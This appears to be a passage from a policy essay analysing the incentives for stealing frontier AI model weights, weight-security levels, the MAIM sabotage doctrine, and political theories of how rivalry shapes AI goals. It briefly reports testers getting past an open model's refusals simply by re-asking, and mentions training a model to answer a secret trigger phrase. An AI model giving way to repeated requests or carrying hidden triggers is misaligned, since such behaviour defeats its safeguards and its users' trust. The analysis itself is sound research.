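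The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of AI models' hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that these models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each require a specific skill. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, and AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used fewer of these tests. For general capability, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a lag of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

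| Estimate | Gap in months | Expected benefit of theft, if costs are 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general, October 2025 | 3 | 45 |
| Epoch AI, general, May 2026 | 4 | 60 |
| AISI, general | 4 to 8 | 60 to 120 |
| AISI, cyber, July 2026 | 4 to 7 | 60 to 105 |
| Epoch AI, cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | 90 to 105 |

The last column uses the invented numbers, so it doesn't show whether theft is worthwhile in reality. But the benefit rises in proportion to the gap, and there are decent reasons to think the gap is larger than the lower figures suggest. Developers can tune their models to well-known public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the LessWrong forum, compared results on public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A measured gap of four months would then be nearly eight, which would make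 theft worthwhile in the example. The analysis relies on imperfect data, though, and some private tests may have run the open models through outside providers that degrade their performance.

Another difficulty is that all of these estimates measure how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have now, whereas a thief wants to know how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. After a sudden jump, the wait could be much longer than the past lag. AISI saw such a jump in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the jump. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 set a new record for open-weight models but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models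 by a wide margin*.

Public tests also miss models that companies keep to themselves. A thief who gets inside a laboratory can take an unreleased model. If the developer would have kept that model private for another three months, a four-month gap in public models becomes a seven-month gap. Chinese companies may have better models than they release, in which case they have less to gain from stealing American ones.

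### What a thief can do with the weights

Stolen weights lose value quickly because the thief can adjust the model with further training but can't easily build the next one. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee points out that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how to do AI research. If the developer trained the model on its internal documents, though, the thief might be able to get the company's secrets by asking the model. Banerjee also suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets too.

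A thief also needs more chips the more it wants to do with a stolen model. One copy is enough to help a small team of hackers, but automating a large part of the thief's economy or research takes thousands of copies running at once. If the owner can run 10,000 copies, a thief with a tenth of the chips can run 1,000. This is one reason a, the usable share, could be small even for a thief with excellent engineers.

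Selling access to a stolen model looks like a poor business. Banerjee gives the example of Russia, which lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. The model's owner could also respond by releasing a better one. A thief might instead sell the weights to another government. Banerjee thinks some governments might pay $100 million or more, but he doubts the weights would be worth much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

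The case for theft is much stronger if the model speeds up AI research itself. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes its owner's research five times as fast. Each month, the owner would do five months' worth of ordinary research while a follower did one, putting the follower another four months' worth behind. Stealing the model could stop the gap from growing, provided the thief had enough chips to use it at a similar scale. Here v grows the longer the follower goes without the model, rather than staying constant as the simple condition assumes.

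### States, companies and companies with state backing

An authoritarian state could want to steal a model's weights to avoid the developer's supervision, but open-weight models weaken this motive because they already offer much of the same freedom. The developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it, refuse certain requests and close accounts. Whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards, and Banerjee lists mass surveillance and weapons development among the possible uses. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, their safeguards did little to hinder the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, but the testers got past this by asking again. A government that wants an unsupervised model can download one today, and would steal only to get the extra capability of a frontier model.

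Democracies spy too, but an authoritarian government can order a company to use stolen material and keep quiet about it, and has less to fear from voters or independent courts if the operation is exposed. This lowers its q and its R, although foreign governments can still punish it.

A company acting alone has a much weaker case for stealing a model. It can usually rent the model it wants, so theft gains it only the benefits of owning the model instead of renting it. To profit from a stolen model, it has to sell a product that uses it, and the more it sells, the more likely it is to get caught. Banerjee notes that a developer can train a model to respond in a recognisable way to a secret phrase, then type that phrase into a suspicious product. Exposure could bring lawsuits that destroy the company. Algorithmic secrets suit a company better, because its engineers can already build them into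 its own models, and it's harder to prove where an idea came from.

A state-backed company combines the advantages of a state and a firm, because it has its own engineers and chips while the state supplies spies and shields it from prosecution at home. The following table illustrates these differences with invented numbers, keeping v at 100 and the chance of exposure at 50%.

| | Chance of success (p) | Usable share (a) | Costs (c + q·R) | Theft pays if the gap exceeds |
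|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20 + 0.5 × 400 = 220 | 44 months |
| Authoritarian state with few AI engineers or chips | 0.3 | 0.2 | 40 + 0.5 × 120 = 100 | about 17 months |
| Company with state backing | 0.3 | 0.7 | 40 + 0.5 × 120 = 100 | about 5 months |

The ranking seems more trustworthy than the figures, but it still depends on v being the same for everyone. A government that expects AI to decide its next war could value a month's access far more than any company would, and might steal even if it could use only a fifth of what it took. Governments also don't always make this calculation, since an intelligence service may collect secrets simply because that is its job.

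### How much security a model needs

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out the standard framework for protecting frontier models. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and staff of frontier AI companies. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and matched them to classes of attacker. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals looking for money to nation-states with vast resources, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

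A developer at security level 1 (SL1) can fend off amateurs. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes SL3 as protection against cybercrime gangs and disloyal employees. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a developer at SL5 could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber powers, whose expertise is years ahead of what the public knows. SL2 and SL4 fall in between.

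In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the strongest attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and put in place. It thought developers could carry out most of its more urgent recommendations within about a year. Those would already help against weaker attackers. In the running example, lowering p from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the break-even gap from just under 7 months to 20 months.

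The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025. Defences may be better than people fear, weights may not be worth the effort of stealing, or successful thieves may keep quiet. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time, but a leak need not involve a rival state or firm.

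### Why companies protect their models too little

When a developer's model weights are stolen, the developer suffers only part of the harm. Its trade secrets are worth less and it may lose some customers. If the thief uses the model to attack hospitals or arm a hostile state, the harm falls on other people. RAND likewise distinguishes the commercial motive for security from the interests of the wider public.

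Suppose a security programme costs 50 and lowers the chance of theft from 30% to 10%. A theft would cost the company 100 and everyone else 400. The programme saves the company 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average, so the company won't pay for it. It saves society 0.2 × 500 = 100, so society would want it. Economists call the cost to everyone else an externality, and factories pollute too much for the same reason if nobody stops them.

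Two features of AI probably weaken developers' incentive to prevent theft. A stolen model is hard to sell at a competitive price, so theft does less damage to the developer's revenue. And a developer that releases a better model every few months may not care much about protecting the old one, even though a thief could still do harm with it.

Strong security also slows research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed five levels for protecting algorithmic secrets, and the upper two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting of staff, and restrictions on remote work and travel. Researchers would know only the parts of the work they needed. For finished models, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built SL5 facilities with limited connections to the outside world and software that doesn't change. A company that accepts such limits risks falling behind competitors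 that don't.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, thinks companies can't solve this themselves. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), he compares the leading laboratories to private nuclear facilities and proposes that the government require strict protection for the most dangerous models, share the cost, and leave low-risk models alone. Supporters of lighter rules reply that companies already have strong reasons to avoid both catastrophe and Chinese domination. They may well be right, but a company with those motives might still not spend its own money to prevent harm that mostly falls on others, particularly if its competitors spend less.

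Arnold treats Chinese penetration of the laboratories as very likely but doesn't show that it has happened, so his description of the threat deserves some caution. More security also isn't always better. RAND acknowledges a lively debate about how well developers need to protect different models, and guarding copies of a model that anyone can download has no benefit.

### What theft does to a race

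In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader keeps its safety level at or below Δ/e, its lead divided by the follower's enmity. If theft cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 at an enmity of 0.5, the leader lowers its safety level from 0.6 to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 80% even though the thief is still behind.

That assumes the leader knows about the theft. If it doesn't, it keeps its safety level at 0.6. The follower, now only 0.1 behind, can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.5. Overtaking is worth almost 0.5 to the follower, compared with 0.3 for accepting defeat, so it takes the risk and wins, with about a 50% chance of disaster. In this example, a theft that the leader discovers is more dangerous than a secret one. Suspicion alone could have a similar effect to discovery, because a leader that can't rule out a theft may act as though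 it has lost its lead.

In both calculations, theft closes a gap in the ability to build the next AI. Stolen algorithmic secrets could do that, but weights alone would help less unless the stolen model was itself a good AI researcher.

Theft could also slow a race if everyone expected it, because there is little point in rushing to be first when the runner-up will soon have the same model. In the worked example of Abraham and colleagues' two-country game, a country's gain from accelerating alone would halve if easy copying raised the value of second place from 2 to 6. This effect could outweigh the loss of safety only if leaders believed in advance that they couldn't keep their secrets. Most leaders probably expect to keep them, or at least to keep them long enough to win.

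### Sabotage and its threat

A state that can't make good use of a stolen model can still try to stop its rival from using one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, build a strategy around this possibility. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

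Hendrycks and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, expect a bid for superintelligence to alarm rivals, who would be in danger whether the state behind it kept control of the system or lost it. Rivals could also stop the project, using anything from covert interference to open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. A government that understands this won't try to seize a monopoly, because it expects rivals to stop the project first. Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers are already in this position.

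They also argue that a state couldn't easily protect such a project. Building data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave them vulnerable to insiders and hackers. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to spell out how they would escalate, place large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs consumer chatbots.

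*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement more tentatively. The threat of sabotage alone could persuade countries to restrain themselves, or they could actually sabotage each other, escalating from cyberattacks towards the destruction of data centres and chip supply chains.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence seems weak in several places. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a state has to attack first. It also has to judge when a rival's research has become intolerable, and no test clearly marks that point. Inspections could help, but Vaynman and Volpe's objection applies, since thorough inspections would expose the secrets that a thief wants.

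The threat may also not be credible, for the same reasons that Rendall and colleagues doubt a state would deliberately attack a rival's AI programme. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that fear can push leaders towards such plans, and note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the Americans didn't go through with it, and China got the bomb. Covert sabotage carries less risk of war, though it would probably delay the developer by only months, because the developer can repair the damage and start again.

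MAIM is also in some tension with the effort to stop theft. Hendrycks and colleagues want strong protection for weights to keep them away from terrorists and rogue states, but they also want great powers to remain able to disrupt each other's projects. Much of the security that would keep out the best foreign spies would also keep out saboteurs, so a government that brought its laboratories up to SL5 might look, from abroad, as if it were preparing to break out of the standoff. Rivals could still use missiles, though Hendrycks and colleagues hope nobody will need to.

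MAIM is persuasive as an account of what a frightened state might do, but Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that it already restrains anyone is much harder to support. Companies in both countries are openly trying to build more capable AI, and no government has publicly threatened to disable their data centres.

### Waiting for an open release

Instead of stealing or building advanced AI, a state can wait for a developer to release an open-weight model, then download it free and legally. It can run the model privately, and the developer can't take it back or change it. Running costs are also low. At advertised prices, one long hacking simulation in AISI's tests cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

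A state that uses a downloaded model is several months behind the frontier, which hardly matters for most purposes. A health ministry won't notice the lag in its chatbot, but a military hacking unit might, because defenders use those months to repair the weaknesses that the newest models find. Even for hacking, a downloaded model can do a great deal. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

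Waiting works only if somebody keeps publishing good models. If Chinese companies stopped, or if Beijing told them to, g would grow quickly for every state without a frontier developer, and theft would become more attractive. A government that worries about this has a reason to build some of its own capacity even if its models are mediocre, because the same engineers and chips would help it use anything it downloaded or stole.

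### Theft in scenarios and games

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, Chinese leaders believe they will probably get only one chance to steal a model from the leading American company, and have to decide whether to take the current one or wait for a better one. They wait, and their spies steal the next model in early 2027. Washington responds with cyberattacks on the Chinese project, which do little damage. The scenario is fiction and doesn't show that such a theft is likely, but it illustrates the choice of when to steal, which the simple condition leaves out. Timing matters because a failed or detected attempt can lead the victim to tighten its security. Banerjee raises the same possibility, though he wouldn't be surprised if thieves got many chances.

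Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe the lessons in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, split into four teams. Two teams usually played the American and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covered about two years, a team could take up to two policy actions and divide its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", openly or in secret. A facilitator then resolved all the moves at once, often with dice.

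Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that players' theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common things they saw across all of the games, but they don't give a count. Governments did most of the spying, but companies spied too. Late in the games, one alliance often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so the second had both a reason to steal and the means. Thefts often surprised victims who had neglected their defences.

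A theft near the end of a game could change the race immediately. Sometimes it led to negotiations between the two blocs, and in other sessions it set off further cyberattacks or military action. Sometimes nobody responded, so both sides deployed very advanced AI and the players rolled dice to see whether it was safe. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, much as Hendrycks and colleagues would expect. The threat of attack evidently didn't deter the leaders in those games. No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every session.

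These results have serious limits as evidence about real governments. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and then wrote the paper from their own recollections. They had kept written records of only 17 of the 43 sessions. The rules gave each team a store of cyber power, which encourages players to use it. Stolen research also seems to have been useful almost immediately, without the struggle for chips and expertise that a real thief would face, and players risked nothing by getting caught. Most players came from Europe or North America, many already worked on AI or were training to, and they had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave. The games therefore show that informed Westerners readily think of theft when they play a government that is falling behind, and that they tend to think of security too late.

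## Theories of how regime type and rivalry shape a developer's goals

The race models assume each player's goals, while political theories try to explain them. Some explain them by what a ruler must do to stay in power at home, and others by pressure from rivals abroad. These two kinds of theory can make different predictions about the same government, because a ruler who gains nothing at home by educating people might still do it to keep up with an enemy.

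### Whom a ruler has to please

Selectorate theory assumes that rulers want first to stay in office and second to control as much money as possible. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, describe a country where some people have a real say in choosing the ruler (the selectorate, S), and the ruler needs the support of a smaller group of them (the winning coalition, W) to stay in power. That smaller group might be a few generals and party bosses in a dictatorship, or close to half of the voters in a democracy.

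The ruler can reward supporters with public goods, such as clean water, or with private goods, such as cars and government contracts. A unit of public goods costs p and benefits everyone, while a unit of private goods costs 1 for each supporter who gets it. Providing g units of public goods and giving each of W supporters z units of private goods therefore costs pg + Wz. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that each supporter's satisfaction is √g + √z, so each extra unit of either good adds a little less than the one before. The cheapest way to keep supporters satisfied is then to spend W/(W + p) of the total on public goods. If p is 100, a ruler with 10 supporters spends 9% on public goods, and a ruler with 1,000 spends 91%.

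Public goods also pay for part of their own cost, because healthy and educated people produce more and pay more tax. If the net price after these taxes is n, the share becomes p/(p + n²/W). Suppose every 100 spent on public goods brings back 60, so n is 40. The ruler with 10 supporters now spends 38% on public goods without having become any kinder. (The prices are invented, and a constant return is a simplification.)

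A leader with a small coalition can also keep its members loyal with small rewards. A rival can promise them a reward for switching sides, but will later pick a permanent coalition from the whole selectorate. A member who defects therefore has only a W/S chance of a lasting place, which is 1% if the coalition has 10 members and the selectorate has 1,000.

Free speech, a free press and the right to assemble are public goods that make people more productive but also help them organise a revolt. In one of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical examples, rulers with coalitions of between 39 and 662 people face a credible threat of revolution. If the coalition has 494 people or fewer, the ruler does best by cutting public goods to make revolt harder. If it is larger, the ruler does best by providing more of them so that fewer people want to revolt. Income that doesn't depend on citizens' work,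 such as oil money or foreign aid, makes cutting public goods more attractive.

The theory predicts that a ruler with a small coalition would pay for AI that keeps factory workers healthy, but not for a chatbot that helps them compare grievances. Medical AI in an authoritarian country is therefore weak evidence that its government has to answer to the public.

The statistical support for selectorate theory is disputed. Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, reran the tests in the 2003 book that set out the theory and found that its method had attributed democracy's effects to coalition size. Once they controlled for democracy properly, most of the important findings disappeared, and the effect on government spending changed direction. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, found more support. Tanzanian districts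 with smaller winning coalitions got more maize vouchers, while those with larger ones got better access to health care.

Clarke and Stone dispute that coalition size explains why democracies treat people better. This matters for AI because, if democracies provide public goods out of habit and belief, a technology that changes a ruler's incentives should have less effect than the formula implies. The size of the coalition is also hard to determine in a one-party state such as China. The theory's predictions differ greatly depending on whether the coalition is a few dozen senior leaders or the party's tens of millions of members.

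### What a ruler can find out

A ruler who wants to serve the public has to know what people want, but people hide their opinions if they fear punishment, and officials who could be dismissed for their failures hide those too. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma: the more a ruler frightens people, the less the ruler knows about how much they support the regime.

The problem can reinforce itself. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a University of Chicago working paper, models how a perfectly rational dictator can end up in an information bubble. Repressing opponents makes the dictator safer for now but makes losing power later more dangerous. The dictator therefore picks loyal subordinates over competent ones, and so makes more bad decisions.

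Authoritarian governments would have a reason to want AI even if they had no foreign rivals, because a system that reads millions of messages could report the public mood without an election or an honest official. Farrell, Newman and Wallace, in *Spirals of Delusion*, think this hope is mistaken because a model learns from what people say and do under censorship, so its output can reflect the regime's own beliefs. Democracies have biased algorithms too, but the people they harm can protest and sometimes get them changed. Under authoritarian rule, much of the bias stays hidden, especially from the people at the top.

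This argument seems stronger for opinions than for facts. People may lie about loving the leader, but their electricity use, hospital visits and purchases are harder to fake. A government could also consult an uncensored foreign model in private while giving its citizens a censored one. And the police can use AI to find the organisers of a protest without understanding why anyone joined it. AI may therefore help a dictator hold on to power while doing much less to improve the dictator's judgment. This would be dangerous in a nuclear power, because the government could repress people more effectively while still basing its foreign policy on bad information.

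### When the state needs fewer people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could remove rulers' main reason for investing in ordinary people. They start from the "resource curse". Smith and Waldner's summary of the research, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, is that many scholars think oil wealth makes a state more likely to be autocratic, badly run, violent and slow-growing. Drago and Laine emphasise the incentive behind this: a government funded by natural resources doesn't need a productive workforce to tax, so it has less reason to build schools.

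Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces workers to have the same effect as oil wealth, on a larger scale. Governments would collect their taxes from AI companies and businesses that use AI. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but the state would have no economic reason to pay for schools because educating people would no longer bring a return. Oil states at least have to prepare for when the oil runs out, while AI keeps improving. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of it in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia.

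Under the selectorate formula, if public goods no longer brought in any taxes, a ruler with 10 supporters would cut them from 38% to 9% of spending, while a ruler with 1,000 supporters would cut them only from 98% to 91%. This fits Drago and Laine's view that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. Their best example is Norway, which was already a well-run democracy when it found oil and now has a fund worth over $300,000 per citizen.

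AI could also shrink the coalition, because a ruler who can replace soldiers and officials with automated weapons and software has fewer people to keep happy. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe how Saddam Hussein purged his party in 1979, reading out the names of 68 supposed plotters at a meeting while the remaining members cheered in relief. They argue that rulers would generally like to shrink their coalitions, but supporters resist because any of them could be next. That resistance matters less if machines can do the supporters' jobs. Drago and Laine cite research on how a small group could use AI to seize power in a coup. A coup normally requires many people to obey, and some of them refuse or reveal the plan, which machines might not do.

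One of several good objections comes from comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had oil and gas income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still 109. Drago and Laine cite the explanation that credible threats of revolt pushed Gulf monarchies such as Oman to build welfare states. They reply that AI surveillance and cheap drones would make such threats less credible, and that rulers could later withdraw the benefits. That is a fair reply, but it makes their argument depend on policing as well as taxes.

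A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* also objects that Norway and Congo, which the essays contrast, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. The commenter thinks the scenario needs AI progress to stop at a convenient point, where machines can do every job but aren't yet dangerous to their owners. In contrast to Drago and Laine, the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* predicts that AI will cause slow governments to break up or retreat to a few basic tasks. A ruler also needs someone to supply and run the AI, and Kruck describes how even the United States struggles to control military innovation by private companies. Engineers and executives might therefore join the ruler's coalition as generals leave it.

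Perhaps the best objection is that AI could make welfare very cheap. Suppose it cuts the price of public goods from 100 to 10, but they no longer raise any tax revenue. The ruler with 10 supporters would then spend 50% on public goods, up from 38%. A dictator could well provide excellent automated medicine, because it would cost almost nothing. But AI wouldn't make a free press any less threatening to the ruler, so people in such a country might live longer while having less say in how they are governed.

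### Whether rivalry squeezes out welfare or pays for it

States with dangerous neighbours can't choose their institutions freely. A state that organises itself badly for war or production may lose territory, or copy its rivals to avoid losing it. Over time, the institutions that remain are those that produce military and economic power, whether or not anyone intended this. This is a form of technological determinism, the idea that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology.

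Morgan MacInnes and others develop the argument in "Anarchy as Architect" (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). As Drago and Laine summarise it, a new technology makes new kinds of society possible, and competition then eliminates those that are too weak. Suppose AI makes two kinds possible. The generous kind scores 9 for welfare and 5 for competitiveness, and the harsh kind scores 3 for welfare and 9 for competitiveness. A country that needs a competitiveness of only 4 to survive can choose the generous kind, but if rivalry raises the requirement to 8, it has to choose the harsh kind, even though the technology is the same.

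New technology can spread power as well as concentrate it. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry, which spread power more widely, and economic inequality fell. Drago and Laine think industry had a similar effect to iron, because factories and markets needed educated workers. They worry that AI will concentrate power, as bronze did.

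According to a second argument, rivalry should improve welfare. A ruler under threat needs healthy soldiers, productive taxpayers and citizens loyal enough not to side with the enemy, so even a dictator has reason to pay for clinics and schools. In the formula, the threat lowers the net price of public goods. If stronger defence is worth another 20 for every 100 spent, that price falls from 40 to 20, and the ruler with 10 supporters raises the public share from 38% to 71%.

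Some evidence supports the premise that threats push rulers to modernise. *Technological Change and the International System* covers two hundred years and finds that countries adopt new technology faster when power is less concentrated among states. It attributes this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion. But adopting technology doesn't necessarily improve people's lives, so the historical record on welfare needs to be checked separately.

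Both predictions assume that rivalry rewards whatever makes a state strong, but they disagree about whether healthy, educated people will still add much to that strength, as they did in the age of mass armies and factories. If AI can do most of the work and fighting, the extra 20 disappears along with the 60 in taxes, and the public share stays at 9% however threatening the enemy is. Today's AI still depends on skilled people to build and use it, so the argument for investing in them probably holds for now, at least for engineers.

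Loyalty is the other complication, because a ruler can win it with better services or demand it through propaganda and surveillance. A foreign enemy provides an excuse for propaganda and surveillance, and free speech may look riskier when a rival could exploit it. Rivalry could therefore lead a government to improve services, for example by building more hospitals, while also censoring more chatbots.

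Competition can also be slow to eliminate inefficient institutions. Strong countries can survive with them for decades, and few modern states disappear because a neighbour has better software. *No True Scotland* points to premodern societies whose technologies diverged surprisingly far, and suggests that more paths are viable than people assume. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue that the technology strategies of the United States, China and the European Union depend on their constitutional powers, legal institutions and relations between government and industry. If they are right, the same foreign pressure would produce different goals in the United States and China.

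### Competing to look better

States with rival political systems also compete for admirers, which can give them a reason to develop useful technology even if it adds nothing to their military strength. In 1953, President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, calls it a tremendous public relations victory that forced the Soviet Union to build reactors abroad too, at high cost. According to an earlier CNAS article (2025), the nuclear and space races also took on ethical, ideological and prestige significance well beyond their military value. With AI, China and the United States might similarly compete to provide medical models to poorer countries.

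Technology seems to bring countries prestige. PRCP's *Do military-technological advancements elevate international status of states?* describes two survey experiments, with 1,002 and 501 American respondents, in which countries gained status from advanced technology, including AI. How a country acquired its capabilities mattered more than earlier researchers had assumed, which could give a government a reason to build AI openly or to hide a theft. But Americans' opinions are weak evidence of how a health minister in Nairobi would choose between two offers.

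A government seeking prestige favours benefits that foreigners can see. It might open an impressive AI hospital abroad while neglecting rural clinics at home, or hide accidents that would damage its image. Patients cured at the hospital would still be better off, whatever the government's motive.

### What competition does to companies

Selection by competition also applies to companies. Suppose a company has revenue of 100 and costs of 70. It can spend 10 on work that earns nothing, such as safety research or free medical tools, and still make a profit of 20. If a rival forces it to cut prices by 20% and sales don't grow, revenue falls to 80 and the profit disappears. The managers then have to drop the unprofitable work or find someone to pay for it.

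Noema's *The Progress Paradox* recalls John Kenneth Galbraith's argument that fierce competition leaves firms too little profit to pay for research, and Kenneth Arrow's argument that firms have little reason to produce knowledge that others can copy immediately. Both fit the worry that distillation will make frontier models unprofitable to develop. But AI companies are spending enormous sums in a very competitive market, presumably because investors expect large profits later. As long as those investors are patient, they can also let a company pursue goals other than profit.

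Competition sometimes supports such goals. A bank may pay more for a model that doesn't leak its data, so some kinds of safety can also be profitable. Companies also compete for staff. Drago and Laine note that technology firms offered high salaries, free meals and even laundry to attract scarce workers. Engineers who are hard to replace can insist on safety work or refuse a military project. They will lose this influence if AI can do their jobs.

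Rivalry between great powers gives companies a source of support besides commercial profit. A government that fears falling behind may buy their products, subsidise their data centres, and protect them from foreign competitors or strict regulation. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of a US-China race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them support from their own government and potentially from others. The idea also lets companies present requests for cheaper electricity or looser rules as patriotic.

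Government money can free a company from market pressure, but it makes the company dependent on the state. A health service that funded a company would steer it towards welfare goals, and an army would steer it towards military ones.

### Three models of a contest over values

Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, combines several of these ideas in three models of how rivalry between the US and China could determine AI's ethical character.

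Under breakaway dominance, one country gets so far ahead that its values spread along with its power, as Britain's language, law and institutions spread with its industrial strength. A government that expects this outcome will put capability before everything else, because it assumes its values will follow. Drexel doubts that either the United States or China can get that far ahead, given how closely Chinese laboratories follow American ones. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons, an earlier technological lead, lasted only four years.

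In the encoded-values model, countries compete over the values they build into their technology and how widely they spread it. China requires its AI to uphold "core socialist values", and Drexel thinks the United States has no comparable vision of what democratic AI should do. He also thinks American companies' products may already weaken democracy more than they strengthen it. He wants Washington to develop such a vision, promote American systems abroad, and stop American firms from helping China's surveillance industry.

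The history Drexel cites makes this model less convincing. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but China turned it into a tool of censorship. Chinese values built into AI may likewise not survive abroad, especially in open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. Most users never retrain a model, though, so default settings could still have a large influence. Drexel concludes that governments have to defend their values actively, and his example supports that.

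Emergent control regimes are rules and institutions that rivals develop gradually out of self-interest. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted limits on nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons, although few people would have predicted this in 1945. Drexel sees such agreements as part of competition. He expects the country that designs the rules to gain advantages, and notes that limits on the number of nuclear weapons let the United States pursue better ones more cheaply. He sees possibilities for similar regimes covering autonomous weapons and AI-assisted gene editing.

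Drexel thinks all three models contain some truth and that American policy is far too focused on breakaway dominance. He writes as an advocate of American success, so his account of Chinese aims deserves the same caution as any rival's account of its opponent, but his criticism of the dominance model doesn't depend on those aims. If neither side can stay far ahead, a government that cares about values has to work on those values directly.

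### What each theory predicts

The table compares what the theories imply would happen to each goal as great-power rivalry rises. Many entries are inferences, because most of these theories weren't about AI and few covered all four goals.

| Theory | Welfare | Ideological | Military | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selectorate theory, small coalition | Rises only where it adds revenue or protects the ruler | Rises if a rival might encourage revolt | Rises to protect the regime | Rises for firms that enrich the coalition |
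| Selectorate theory, large coalition | Stays high | Little change | Rises, because defence benefits everyone | Rises if growth pays for public goods |
| Dictator's information problem | Suffers from bad information | Rises, with more surveillance and censorship | Rises, with more misjudgment | No clear prediction |
| Intelligence curse | Falls as AI replaces workers and soldiers | No clear prediction | Rises | Rises, because AI firms supply the revenue |
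| Selection by competition | Falls unless it adds to power | Falls unless it adds to power | Rises | Rises if it adds to power |
| Threat and public goods | Rises while strength depends on people | Rises, to secure loyalty | Rises | Rises, to pay for defence |
| Competition to look better | Rises where foreigners can see it | Rises, as each side promotes its system | Rises where weapons bring prestige | Exports rise, even at a loss |
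| Competition between firms | Falls unless customers pay for it | Falls unless customers pay for it | Rises if armies pay well | Rises |
| State support for firms | Rises if the state buys public services | Rises if the state demands it | Rises if the army is the customer | Rises, with less market pressure |
| Breakaway dominance | Waits until one side has won | Waits until one side has won | Rises | Rises |
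| Encoded values | Depends on the values built in | Rises | Little change | Rises through exports |
| Emergent control regimes | Rises if the rules prevent harm | Rises, as each side claims to be responsible | Continues within agreed limits | Falls where the rules restrict sales |

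## What earlier rivalries show about theft and about welfare

The Cold War provides some of the best evidence on theft and welfare. The Soviet Union and East Germany stole technology on a large scale, and researchers have since estimated how much it helped them. Governments on both sides also expanded pensions and health care while they armed against each other, so we can use the period to test whether rivalry leads governments to spend less on welfare or more.

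### The Soviet atomic bomb

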